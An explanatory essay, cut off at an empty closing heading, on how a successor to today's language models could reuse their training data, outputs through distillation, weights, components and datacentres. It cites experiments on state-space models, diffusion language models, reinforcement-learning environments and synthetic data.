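# What a new AI paradigm could inherit from the old one: data, distilled knowledge, hybrid designs and datacentres

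## What a new AI paradigm could take over from the old one

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly calculating which fragment is likely to come next. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents that write software with little supervision. Nearly all of the strongest models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers also train them in much the same way, first on an enormous amount of text and then on tasks and feedback. This combination of design and training is the dominant approach to AI today.

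Some prominent researchers expect a different approach to overtake the current one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at Google DeepMind, have left to build a successor. Each of their start-ups has raised over $1 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. The article also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling up the current approach will stop working soon, so a successor may never be needed.

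If a new AI paradigm does arrive, people will already have built a great deal for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A successor that reuses some of what this money bought avoids part of that cost. How much it can inherit in this way depends on how language models work and how far the successor departs from them.

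### How developers make a language model

A developer first splits text into tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights.

Pretraining sets them. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token; an algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. Written out, the model treats the probability of a text as a product,

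p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

in which each factor depends on everything to its left. Models that write this way, one token at a time from left to right, are autoregressive. Nobody types in grammar or facts. Whatever the network has picked up sits in the weights.

The transformer differs from other networks in how it uses context, through a method called attention. It stores every earlier token and can look up any of them directly when it computes the next one. This is powerful, but its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, and its computation grows with the square of the length.

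Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on good example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on problems with checkable solutions. The model attempts a piece of code or a proof, a program marks the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a pass. Developers then freeze the weights and put the model into use. Transformer stresses that most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining, but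 the Safety Report attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used. The old paradigm's assets therefore include practice problems and automatic markers as well as text.

### Four distances of successor

Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science who made the word "paradigm" famous, used it to mean the theories, tools and assumptions that govern progress in a discipline, according to *Paradigms and theory choice in AI*. In AI the word is used much more loosely. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, suggests a family tree that runs from neural networks in the 1950s through multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. One can then ask where any proposed successor would branch off from the line that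 led to today's language models. LeCun's proposal would branch off after deep learning and before the transformer. The critic Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else entirely.

The earlier a new paradigm branches off from the old one, the less it should be able to reuse. This is only a rough guide, but it helps to sort the candidates into four groups by their distance from the old paradigm.

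The shortest step replaces a type of layer inside the network. A state-space model (SSM) does without attention's store of tokens and compresses the past into a state of fixed size. In Mamba-2, a widely used design, the state h changes with each token x by the rule

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

Each step multiplies the old state by a factor α between 0 and 1 and adds the current token's contribution. Memory use stays constant however long the text becomes, but in earlier models of this family the trade-off was failure at simple bookkeeping, such as telling whether a string of bits holds an odd or even number of ones. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the update rule so that its model solves synthetic tests of this sort. At 1.5 billion weights, the model scored 2.2 percentage points above a transformer on average across language tests. That is small by current standards, but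 large hybrids, which mix such layers with attention, already exist. Everything around the layer stays the same, including tokens, text and next-token prediction.

A diffusion language model can keep the network and change the exercise. In the commonest version the training program picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, hides each token of a text with probability t, and trains the network to restore what is hidden. The quantity to maximise is the average of

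(1/t) × log p(original tokens | masked text)

where dividing by t corrects for how much of the text was missing. To write, the model starts from a row of masks, fills them all in, keeps a few of the guesses (usually the most confident) and repeats. Because one pass can settle many tokens, such models can produce over a thousand tokens a second. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, call this an alternative paradigm, yet they also point out that diffusion prescribes a way of training and sampling and leaves the architecture open. Researchers have run it on transformers for text and on a state-space model for DNA, so a successor can differ from the incumbent in layer and objective at once.

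Nobody has yet trained a diffusion language model at the scale of the leading autoregressive models. Some studies found that diffusion models need 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to predict text equally well, though Kuleshov and colleagues report that later work has improved on this.

The next group changes how systems learn. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that summary rather than words or pixels. The aim is to build a world model, an internal picture of how actions lead to consequences. Silver's company relies on reinforcement learning from the start, with no human examples to imitate. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues for agents that learn mostly from their own experience. Both programmes are young. The head of Odyssey, a world-model company, compared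 today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

The most extreme case is a learner that works like the human brain. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He guesses that a machine version could be trained to human level and run on something like one gaming graphics card. No such system exists, and he presents the figure as an opinion about what the brain computes. A successor that needed so little data and compute would have little use for existing stockpiles of either.

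### Five assets

What the incumbent would leave behind falls under five heads:

- data: the collected and filtered text, but also images, video, practice problems and the programs that mark them
- outputs: whatever existing models can generate on request, which developers can use as synthetic data (training material that a model wrote or rewrote) or for distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the answers or internal signals of an old one, the teacher
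- weights: the trained numbers themselves, which weight conversion carries over into a model of a new design before a short period of further training
- components: working parts that go on doing their old job inside a new system, from a single attention layer to a complete language model
- infrastructure: datacentres, chips, power supply and the software that runs on them

Both the outputs and the weights of an old model can carry over what it has learned. Anyone with access to the model can collect its outputs, and a new model trained on them can have any internal structure. Reusing the weights requires having the file and a new design similar enough to accept them.

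| Successor | Data | Outputs | Weights | Components | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layer type (state-space model) | Yes, unchanged | Yes | Yes, apart from the replaced layers | Yes, as in today's hybrids | Yes, with some new low-level code |
| New objective (diffusion language model) | Yes, unchanged | Yes | Yes; several models began this way | Yes, for example an old model that reads the context | Yes |
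| World model that predicts representations | Video more than text | Perhaps, as descriptions and labels | Few | Perhaps, a language model for instructions | Yes |
| Agent that learns from experience | Practice environments more than text | Possible, but against the idea | Possible, but against the idea | Perhaps, as a tool the agent uses | Yes, also for simulations |
| Brain-like learner | Little needed | Little needed | Probably none | Doubtful | Hardly for training; yes for running copies |

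The entries for layers and objectives are based on working models. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two transformers, one autoregressive and one masked diffusion, trained on the same data with the same compute budget and hardware. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) likewise holds architecture and data pipeline fixed and varies only the order in which the models predict tokens. Neither experiment was designed to study inheritance, but both required the old data and machines to work with the new objective. Weights can be reused too, and *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a growing trend of adapting autoregressive models to diffusion while largely preserving what they gained from pretraining.

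The entries in the remaining rows are guesses based on stated designs, and some depend on what the builders want. An agent that learns from experience could start from a language model's weights. Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake". The material most useful to world-model companies barely exists yet, so start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

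Infrastructure is the only asset that every paradigm in the table can use, including the brain-like learner. Byrnes estimates that training one needs no datacentre, but he expects the world's existing chips to be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

### Entry level, cost of parity and what comes after

The head start is what the successor gains by inheriting assets instead of starting from nothing. It has two measures. The entry level is the successor's capability when it first becomes a usable system. The parity requirement is the resources its developers need to match the incumbent's best system on some stated measure, such as a set of tests. If parity would take 10²⁵ FLOP from nothing and 10²⁴ FLOP with inherited assets (invented numbers), inheritance has cut the compute required tenfold.

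A new paradigm that starts at a low level need not be very expensive to develop or produce poor results in the end. AlphaZero, Silver's 2017 game-playing program at DeepMind, started with no example games or other inherited knowledge of chess, yet it beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess engines.

The reverse case is more common. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability for about 3% of the training compute, but it was still behind. A successor that matches the incumbent using little compute has shown that it can absorb what the incumbent already does, but it needs more than that to get ahead or to improve faster from then on.

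This later rate of improvement depends on how capability rises with training compute, which Epoch AI plots as a line. Some innovations shift the line sideways, so that reaching any level of capability takes less compute by the same factor. Others, called scale-dependent improvements, make the line steeper, so their advantage grows with the size of the run. The transformer seems to have been one of these. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, reports that its advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the lines to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. The experiments stopped at least five orders of magnitude short of that, so that figure deserves little trust, though the finding that the advantage grows with compute is better supported.

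Unlike a steeper scaling line, inherited weights save a roughly fixed amount of compute. If they save the successor 10²⁵ FLOP, that is half of a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run but only 1% of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The benefit of good data lasts longer, because it helps every run that uses it, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, a successor inherits much of that progress if it can train on the incumbent's data, and otherwise has to find its own equivalent.

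How large a head start would a successor have at each distance from language models, and would it make the change of paradigm smoother or sharper? A sharp change would show up as a jump, with the best available capability rising much faster than its previous trend. Alexander expects a new paradigm to take over wherever language models stop and to continue at the same rate, partly because the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT were mostly spent scaling up, which is now done. But that would also let a much better method go from first trial to full size very quickly. Byrnes expects something close to that, while Ryan Greenblatt, in his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts weaker early versions, mixed with language models and running on large clusters.

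## Reusing the old paradigm's training data

Training data should be the easiest asset for a new paradigm to inherit. People wrote most of it for each other, and a developer can feed it to any design that accepts text. But AI companies now also spend billions of dollars a year on data made for their own models. Some of this data is so specific to those models that a different kind of learner might get little from it.

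### What the data consists of

Most of the training data, by volume, is filtered web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training sets, began with 5.1 million Common Crawl files from 2013 to 2022, which take up 340 terabytes when compressed. A developer extracts the text from the web code, removes duplicates and discards documents that are too short or too long. The developer often then trains a small classifier to tell good text, such as Wikipedia, from unfiltered web pages, and keeps only the documents that score well. Finally, the developer decides what share of the mixture should come from web text, books and other sources.

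None of this depends on attention or any other part of the transformer. The newest filters are slightly less neutral, because they keep the documents that a classifier predicts will improve the performance of today's models.

Developers also pay specialists to write example answers. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay, describes job adverts seeking lawyers to write realistic securities filings and people to turn old documents into polished Word files. A successor could be trained to imitate these examples too, but developers commission them to fill gaps in current models, and a successor may have different gaps.

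Preference data, which records which of two answers a person liked better, is probably tied more closely to the old paradigm. The answers usually come from a language model, so the judgements are about language models' mistakes. The evidence that this matters is old and indirect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) trained a scoring model on pairs of Reddit texts. Pairs that included a model-written text prepared it better for two later tests than pairs written only by people, possibly because the tests contained model-written text too. If so, old preference data would help less with a successor that makes different mistakes.

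Reinforcement-learning environments are the most expensive data per item. An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a folder of code or a working copy of a shopping website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups, put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a single year.

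A grader that runs a program against tests works the same way whatever wrote the program. Any learner that can take the actions an environment allows can therefore use that environment, provided the tasks are suitably difficult for it.

### Crossing seven recipes with seven corpora

Training several designs on the same series of datasets can show how much better data would help a new design. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published such an experiment in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one openly published model recipe (the architecture and its training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (a far larger and more carefully filtered selection from the whole web).

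They trained combinations of the two at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best balance of model size and amount of text at each budget. Researchers normally compare pretrained models by how well they predict unseen text, but that would be unfair when the models were trained on different text, so they used the OLMES score, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

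They then turned the scores into compute savings. If the 2019 baseline needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach some score and a newer combination needs a tenth of that, the gain is tenfold. At the 10¹⁹ FLOP budget, moving from the 2019 to the 2025 corpus gave a 12.0x gain, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x.

What matters most for inheritance is how the two gains combine. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the experimenters trained all 49 combinations and fitted the formula

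score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect

which explained 88% of the variance in the scores. In this formula, switching to a better corpus adds the same number of points whatever the recipe. A new recipe would then benefit from six years of work on data without anyone having to redo it. Had each corpus worked well only with recipes of its own time, the formula would have fitted badly.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 88%. The grid had only one run per combination, so the other 12% mixes noise with real interaction between recipe and corpus. The gains also overlap when measured in compute. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x gives about 44x, but the experimenters measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over six years. Some of a successor's own improvements might likewise save the same compute as the better data.

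The runs were also tiny. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million weights, and the largest runs use at least ten million times as much compute. The experimenters think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb bad text along with the good. They also point out that many recipe improvements were valuable because they let developers train at enormous scale without the run breaking down, a benefit that wouldn't appear in small runs.

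The ranking of the corpora also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suspect that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might be different for a successor built for another purpose.

The main limitation is that all seven recipes are transformers, and evidence from other designs is thinner and less direct. *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which Waleffe and colleagues trained transformers and state-space models (Mamba), each with 8 billion weights, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformers on some tasks. Each run used about 17,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in Patel's experiment, so a new type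 of layer can make good use of ordinary text at large scale.

Better data also helps somewhat larger transformers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares an old and a new data mixture by training a model with 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of each. The new mixture gave better results on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gains in mathematics and code.

Training procedures seem to transfer less well than text. Developers had mostly used Meta's Llama models to work out methods for extending a model to longer documents. The research institute Ai2 found that these methods often failed to transfer even to other transformers. Developers of a new paradigm may therefore be able to reuse the old corpus but still have to work out how best to train on it.

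### How much past progress came from data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had earlier proposed almost the same experiment and bet that most of the gains would come from the datasets. He claims that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, considers Millidge's argument the best he knows for that view. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. It performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, though its architecture and training setup are practically the same. Millidge credits the improvement almost entirely to larger datasets aimed at the skills that developers test. He argues from experience in the field and gives no detailed measurements.

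Millidge's argument also suggests that the old paradigm's training data is worth less than test scores imply. He compares current models to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. He guesses that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. A successor trained on the newer data would be prepared for the same tests.

In his Epoch AI article, Ho doubts that data alone can explain the speed of progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast gains. Another possible explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues added up the known algorithmic improvements from 2012 to 2023, and the total fell short of an earlier estimate of overall progress by a factor of only about three, which leaves little for data to explain. But these estimates measured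 how well models predict text, and better training data improves results much more on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, works through a single case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73, a roughly 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests how the total might break down:

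| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Optimisations for a particular setup | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

All four factors are guesses, chosen to multiply to the known total, and Byrnes says he did not check them in detail. If they are right, a successor that used the same data and equally cheap hardware would keep a 48-fold saving. Its developers would have to find their own equivalent of the remaining 12.5-fold saving.

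Comments on Byrnes's post show how hard it is to separate data from method. One commenter pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, and took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set held about 20 times as much text from books. If that explains the result, a successor could get much of the same advantage from the books alone. Otherwise, it would need whatever DeepMind knew about training.

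Another commenter objected to the whole division, because practice problems for reinforcement learning were useless to language models until somebody found a way to train on them. Conversely, a new method could have no use for the old data.

### Learners that gain less

Written text mostly records what people concluded or produced, and leaves out the steps they took to get there. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of a dataset that contains finished financial spreadsheets but nothing on how people built them. Adding more finished spreadsheets would not supply the missing steps.

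World models get more from video and recordings of movement than from text, but these have not been enough so far. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, developers have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, but robots still cannot do complex, open-ended work. An agent that learns from its own experience has even less use for text, because it needs to see the results of its own actions, including its mistakes.

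Existing environments look like a better match for that agent. The difficulty is that developers set the tasks at the level of a capable language model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes n attempts at a task and receives rewards r₁ to rₙ. The algorithm strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

which is the attempt's reward minus the average. If every attempt fails, every A is zero and the weights do not change.

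Barber and Denain report that environment buyers want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. For a weaker learner that passes once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%. However good its learning method, this learner could gain almost nothing from an environment that works well for the incumbent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the starting model.

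Developers can fix this, but they may have to build new tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small language model to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped map to the tip of one branch. On maps with ten branches of ten points each, the model never succeeded. Four training methods failed, including three designed to cope with rare rewards. Mixing in an equal number of maps with five branches of five points each solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Maps with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then stop.

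Another remedy is partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) rewarded a model for each test its program passed, rather than only for passing them all. For a while, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test, but then it suddenly found a strategy that solved nearly all the problems.

Language models earn their first rewards in these environments largely because they were pretrained on text, which also lets them read the instructions. A successor without this pretraining would need another way to earn its first reward, so the environments are most useful to a learner that also trains on the text.

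When a new paradigm arrives, the inherited data will also lack material about it, so AI assistants will be less useful for developing it. Forethought, which calls this a "paradigm tax", points out that current AI systems can help with AI research partly because they trained on millions of posts and a great deal of code about transformers. It expects AI systems to write much of the missing material eventually, but expects the gap to cause some delay.

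### The stock of human text

A successor that learns mainly from text would inherit a supply that is already running short. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for training on the same text several times. The paper gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

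That window has now begun. Frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Forethought judges that the shortage of good text is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, although reinforcement learning and other techniques have kept overall progress going. The shortage also worries people who work on alternatives. Albert Gu, who co-invented Mamba, writes in *More learning, less data* that new sources of training data are running out.

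Transformers improved while developers could keep collecting more text. A successor's developers would have all of that text from the start, but they could not count on the supply growing as much afterwards.

Developers might get more from each token. Villalobos and colleagues had already raised their estimate of the stock of text several-fold since 2022, after other researchers found that well-filtered web text could beat hand-picked collections and that models could train on the same text more than once. Too much repetition makes a model memorise its training text and lose general skill. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, reduced this problem by setting a standard penalty on large weights to 30 times its usual strength. A new training objective may also help, since masked diffusion models have beaten autoregressive ones in experiments where text was scarce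 and compute was plentiful.

Making transformers bigger would not do nearly as much. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are constants. Even an infinitely large model would only remove the middle term. *The data black hole at the center of AI* calculates that this would cut the data needed for a given error by a factor of about ten. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million tokens before adulthood, close to a million times fewer than the largest models train on.

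A successor that learned as efficiently as a person would not run into the limit. If it needed 200 million tokens of text, less than a fortieth of OpenWebText, the oldest corpus in Patel's experiment, would be enough. Byrnes goes further and expects a future paradigm whose capabilities do not rely on training data at all.

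## Learning from the outputs of existing models

Human writing may be running short, but existing language models can produce as much new text as anyone will pay for. A successor could learn from this text through distillation, which began as a way to shrink models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that people tend to equate a model's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how a different kind of model could hold the same knowledge. They proposed thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, any design that can learn the same mapping can, in principle, hold the same knowledge.

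### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a model learns only from the correct answer, while in distillation the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the other answers. These probabilities contain information that the label lacks. For example, an image recogniser shown a photo of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot".

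Such probabilities are often too small to affect training, so developers soften them. The network first computes a raw score z for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. At T = 2, a teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student then trains to reduce

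loss = (1 − λ) × H(true answer, student) + λ × T² × KL(teacher, student)

H is the cross-entropy, which for a single true answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The T² makes up for the weaker corrections that softening produces, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the true answer. (They wrote the teacher's term as a cross-entropy too, which leads to the same corrections.)

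Suppose a question has three options, the first is right, and T is 1. For each option, the correction is the student's probability minus the target. Training lowers the option's score if the correction is positive and raises it if negative.

| | Option 1 (right) | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Correction from the true label | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
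| Correction from the teacher | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both targets raise the student's probability for option 1 and lower it for the other two. Training on the true label continues to raise option 1 until its probability is 1. With the teacher's target, the correction shrinks to zero as the student's probabilities reach 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the student also learns that option 2 is twice as plausible as option 3 and that the answer is somewhat uncertain.

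Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how much this extra information helps. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened answers, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples, and it still misread only 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test. After they raised a single number that controls how readily it answers "3", it misread only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave that certain 2s, 5s or 8s were 3s.

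### What each kind of output demands of the student

A language model teacher's full probabilities cover every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text. The student needs the same vocabulary to compare its own probabilities with these, or its developers need some way to translate. A world model that predicts abstract summaries has no token probabilities to compare. A diffusion language model has them, but they differ slightly in meaning from the teacher's, because an autoregressive teacher predicts a missing token from only the text to its left, while the student uses the text on both sides.

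Training on sampled text requires much less. The developer asks the teacher questions, saves the answers, and trains the student on them as if people had written them. The saved text may include reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes out before it answers. These can supply some of the intermediate steps that finished human documents leave out.

On average, sampled answers correct the student in the same way as the full probabilities. In the example above, a teacher that samples answers from its probabilities picks option 1 in 70% of cases, option 2 in 20% and option 3 in 10%. If the student treats each sampled answer as the true one, its average correction is again −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The individual corrections are much noisier, so the student needs more examples. Hinton and colleagues likewise expected students to need less data with full probabilities, which give more information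 per example.

Existing models can also write or rewrite entire training corpora, for instance by turning web pages into questions and answers. In a rewrite, the facts can come from the original page, and the model only has to interpret and rephrase it.

Sampled answers and rewritten corpora are both just text files, so a state-space model, a diffusion model or a brain-like learner that can read could train on them as it would on any other text. Only methods that match the teacher's internal signals layer by layer need a similar design. (Many AI companies forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs, but that is an obstacle of a different sort.)

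### A transformer that learned from a convolutional network

Image recognition offers a precedent for distillation across a change of architecture. From 2012, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, dominated the field. When researchers applied the transformer to images, it matched convolutional networks only after pretraining on about 300 million labelled pictures from a private dataset. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) trained an image transformer on only the 1.3 million pictures in the public ImageNet collection and tried several teachers. Without a teacher, the transformer classified 81.8% of the test images correctly.

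| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Convolutional, 21 million weights | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Convolutional, 39 million weights | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Convolutional, 84 million weights | 82.9% | 83.1% |

The transformer teacher added almost nothing to the student's accuracy, while a convolutional network that was less accurate than the student added nearly a percentage point. Convolutional networks have useful assumptions built into their design, such as neighbouring pixels being related, which a transformer has to learn from examples. Touvron and colleagues suspect that the student picked up some of these assumptions from the teacher's answers, though they concede that this is hard to prove formally. Consistent with their explanation, a transformer trained without a teacher disagreed with the convolutional network on 13.3% of images,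 while the distilled one disagreed on 10.2%.

In these experiments, copying only the teacher's top choice gave 83.0% accuracy, while copying its softened probabilities gave 81.8%, no better than training without a teacher. A successor that can learn only from sampled answers may therefore lose less than the theory suggests, although image labels are much simpler than text.

The teacher accounted for a fairly small part of the improvement. Most of it came from working out how to train the new design, which copying from the old one would not have done. At a higher image resolution, an earlier transformer trained on ImageNet alone reached 77.9% accuracy. Better training settings took the same design to 83.1%, adding the convolutional teacher raised this to 84.5%, and training longer with the teacher raised it to 85.2%. This last figure beat the 84.15% of the version pretrained on the huge private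 dataset. The teacher had trained on the same 1.3 million pictures as the student, so the improvement didn't come from extra data.

### When a teacher saves compute

Whether distillation is cheaper than ordinary training depends on which costs one counts. By the usual approximation, training a model takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, and running it takes 2. The whole process then costs

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

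where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The middle term is the cost of running the teacher over the student's training text.

Suppose a student with 1 billion weights trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, running the teacher takes 2 × 10²¹ and training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10²². Training the student accounts for only about 4% of the total.

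*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training under four ways of counting the compute used. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's full set of probabilities.

If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a better model. If the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes, distillation gives a better model up to a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does just as well, even if the teacher's compute isn't counted.

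A successor would be well placed to use distillation, because the incumbent's developers have already paid to train the teachers. At most it would pay to run them. But the advantage fades as the training run grows, so distillation would help a new paradigm most while its training runs are still small. A shortage of human text could prolong the benefit, since Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation does better when the student has few tokens to train on.

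The strongest available model isn't always the best teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues improved the teacher, the student improved up to a point and then got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The student struggles more to match a much more capable teacher, and the gap depends on how well each can learn, which is only partly a matter of size. An early version of a new paradigm might therefore learn more from a middling language model than from the best one. The experiments used only transformers and measured how well they predict English web text, so the exact thresholds would probably differ for another design.

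### Rewriting old text

Existing models can also improve the text that a successor would inherit anyway. Early projects had a strong model write textbooks and stories from memory. An approach that uses less compute, and has since become standard, has a small model rephrase real web pages in a more useful form. *BeyondWeb* takes this second approach, and Datology AI, which sells it, also ran the tests.

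Datology trained models with 8 billion weights on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. After 23.2 billion tokens, the models matched the final score of a model trained on ordinary web text, a 7.7-fold reduction in training tokens. Part of that reduction must come from filtering, because the synthetic text was rewritten from selected high-quality pages, while the ordinary web text had hardly been cleaned. The reduction was 2.7-fold against the best rival synthetic dataset, which also started from selected pages. Neither figure includes the computation used for rewriting.

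Smaller experiments suggest where the benefit comes from. Datology trained models with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens and gave them 14 tests:

- Training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text gave an average score of 45.5%.
- Replacing the second pass with plain summaries of the text raised it to about 47%.
- Textbook-style material that a much larger model had written did about as well as the summaries.
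- BeyondWeb's mixture of rewriting styles reached 50.4%.

Summaries help because they pack more information into each token. The mixture also adds formats that are rare on the web, such as conversations.

Datology AI also found that a model with 3 billion weights rewrites text almost as well as one with 8 billion, and that a better model doesn't reliably produce better training text. Rewriting is therefore the most widely available form of inheritance, since a small, freely downloadable model is enough. But it gives a new paradigm little advantage over the current one, whose developers already use it. All the models trained on the rewritten text in these tests were ordinary transformers. A new kind of model could train on the same text, but how much it would gain is unknown.

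### Catching up and getting ahead

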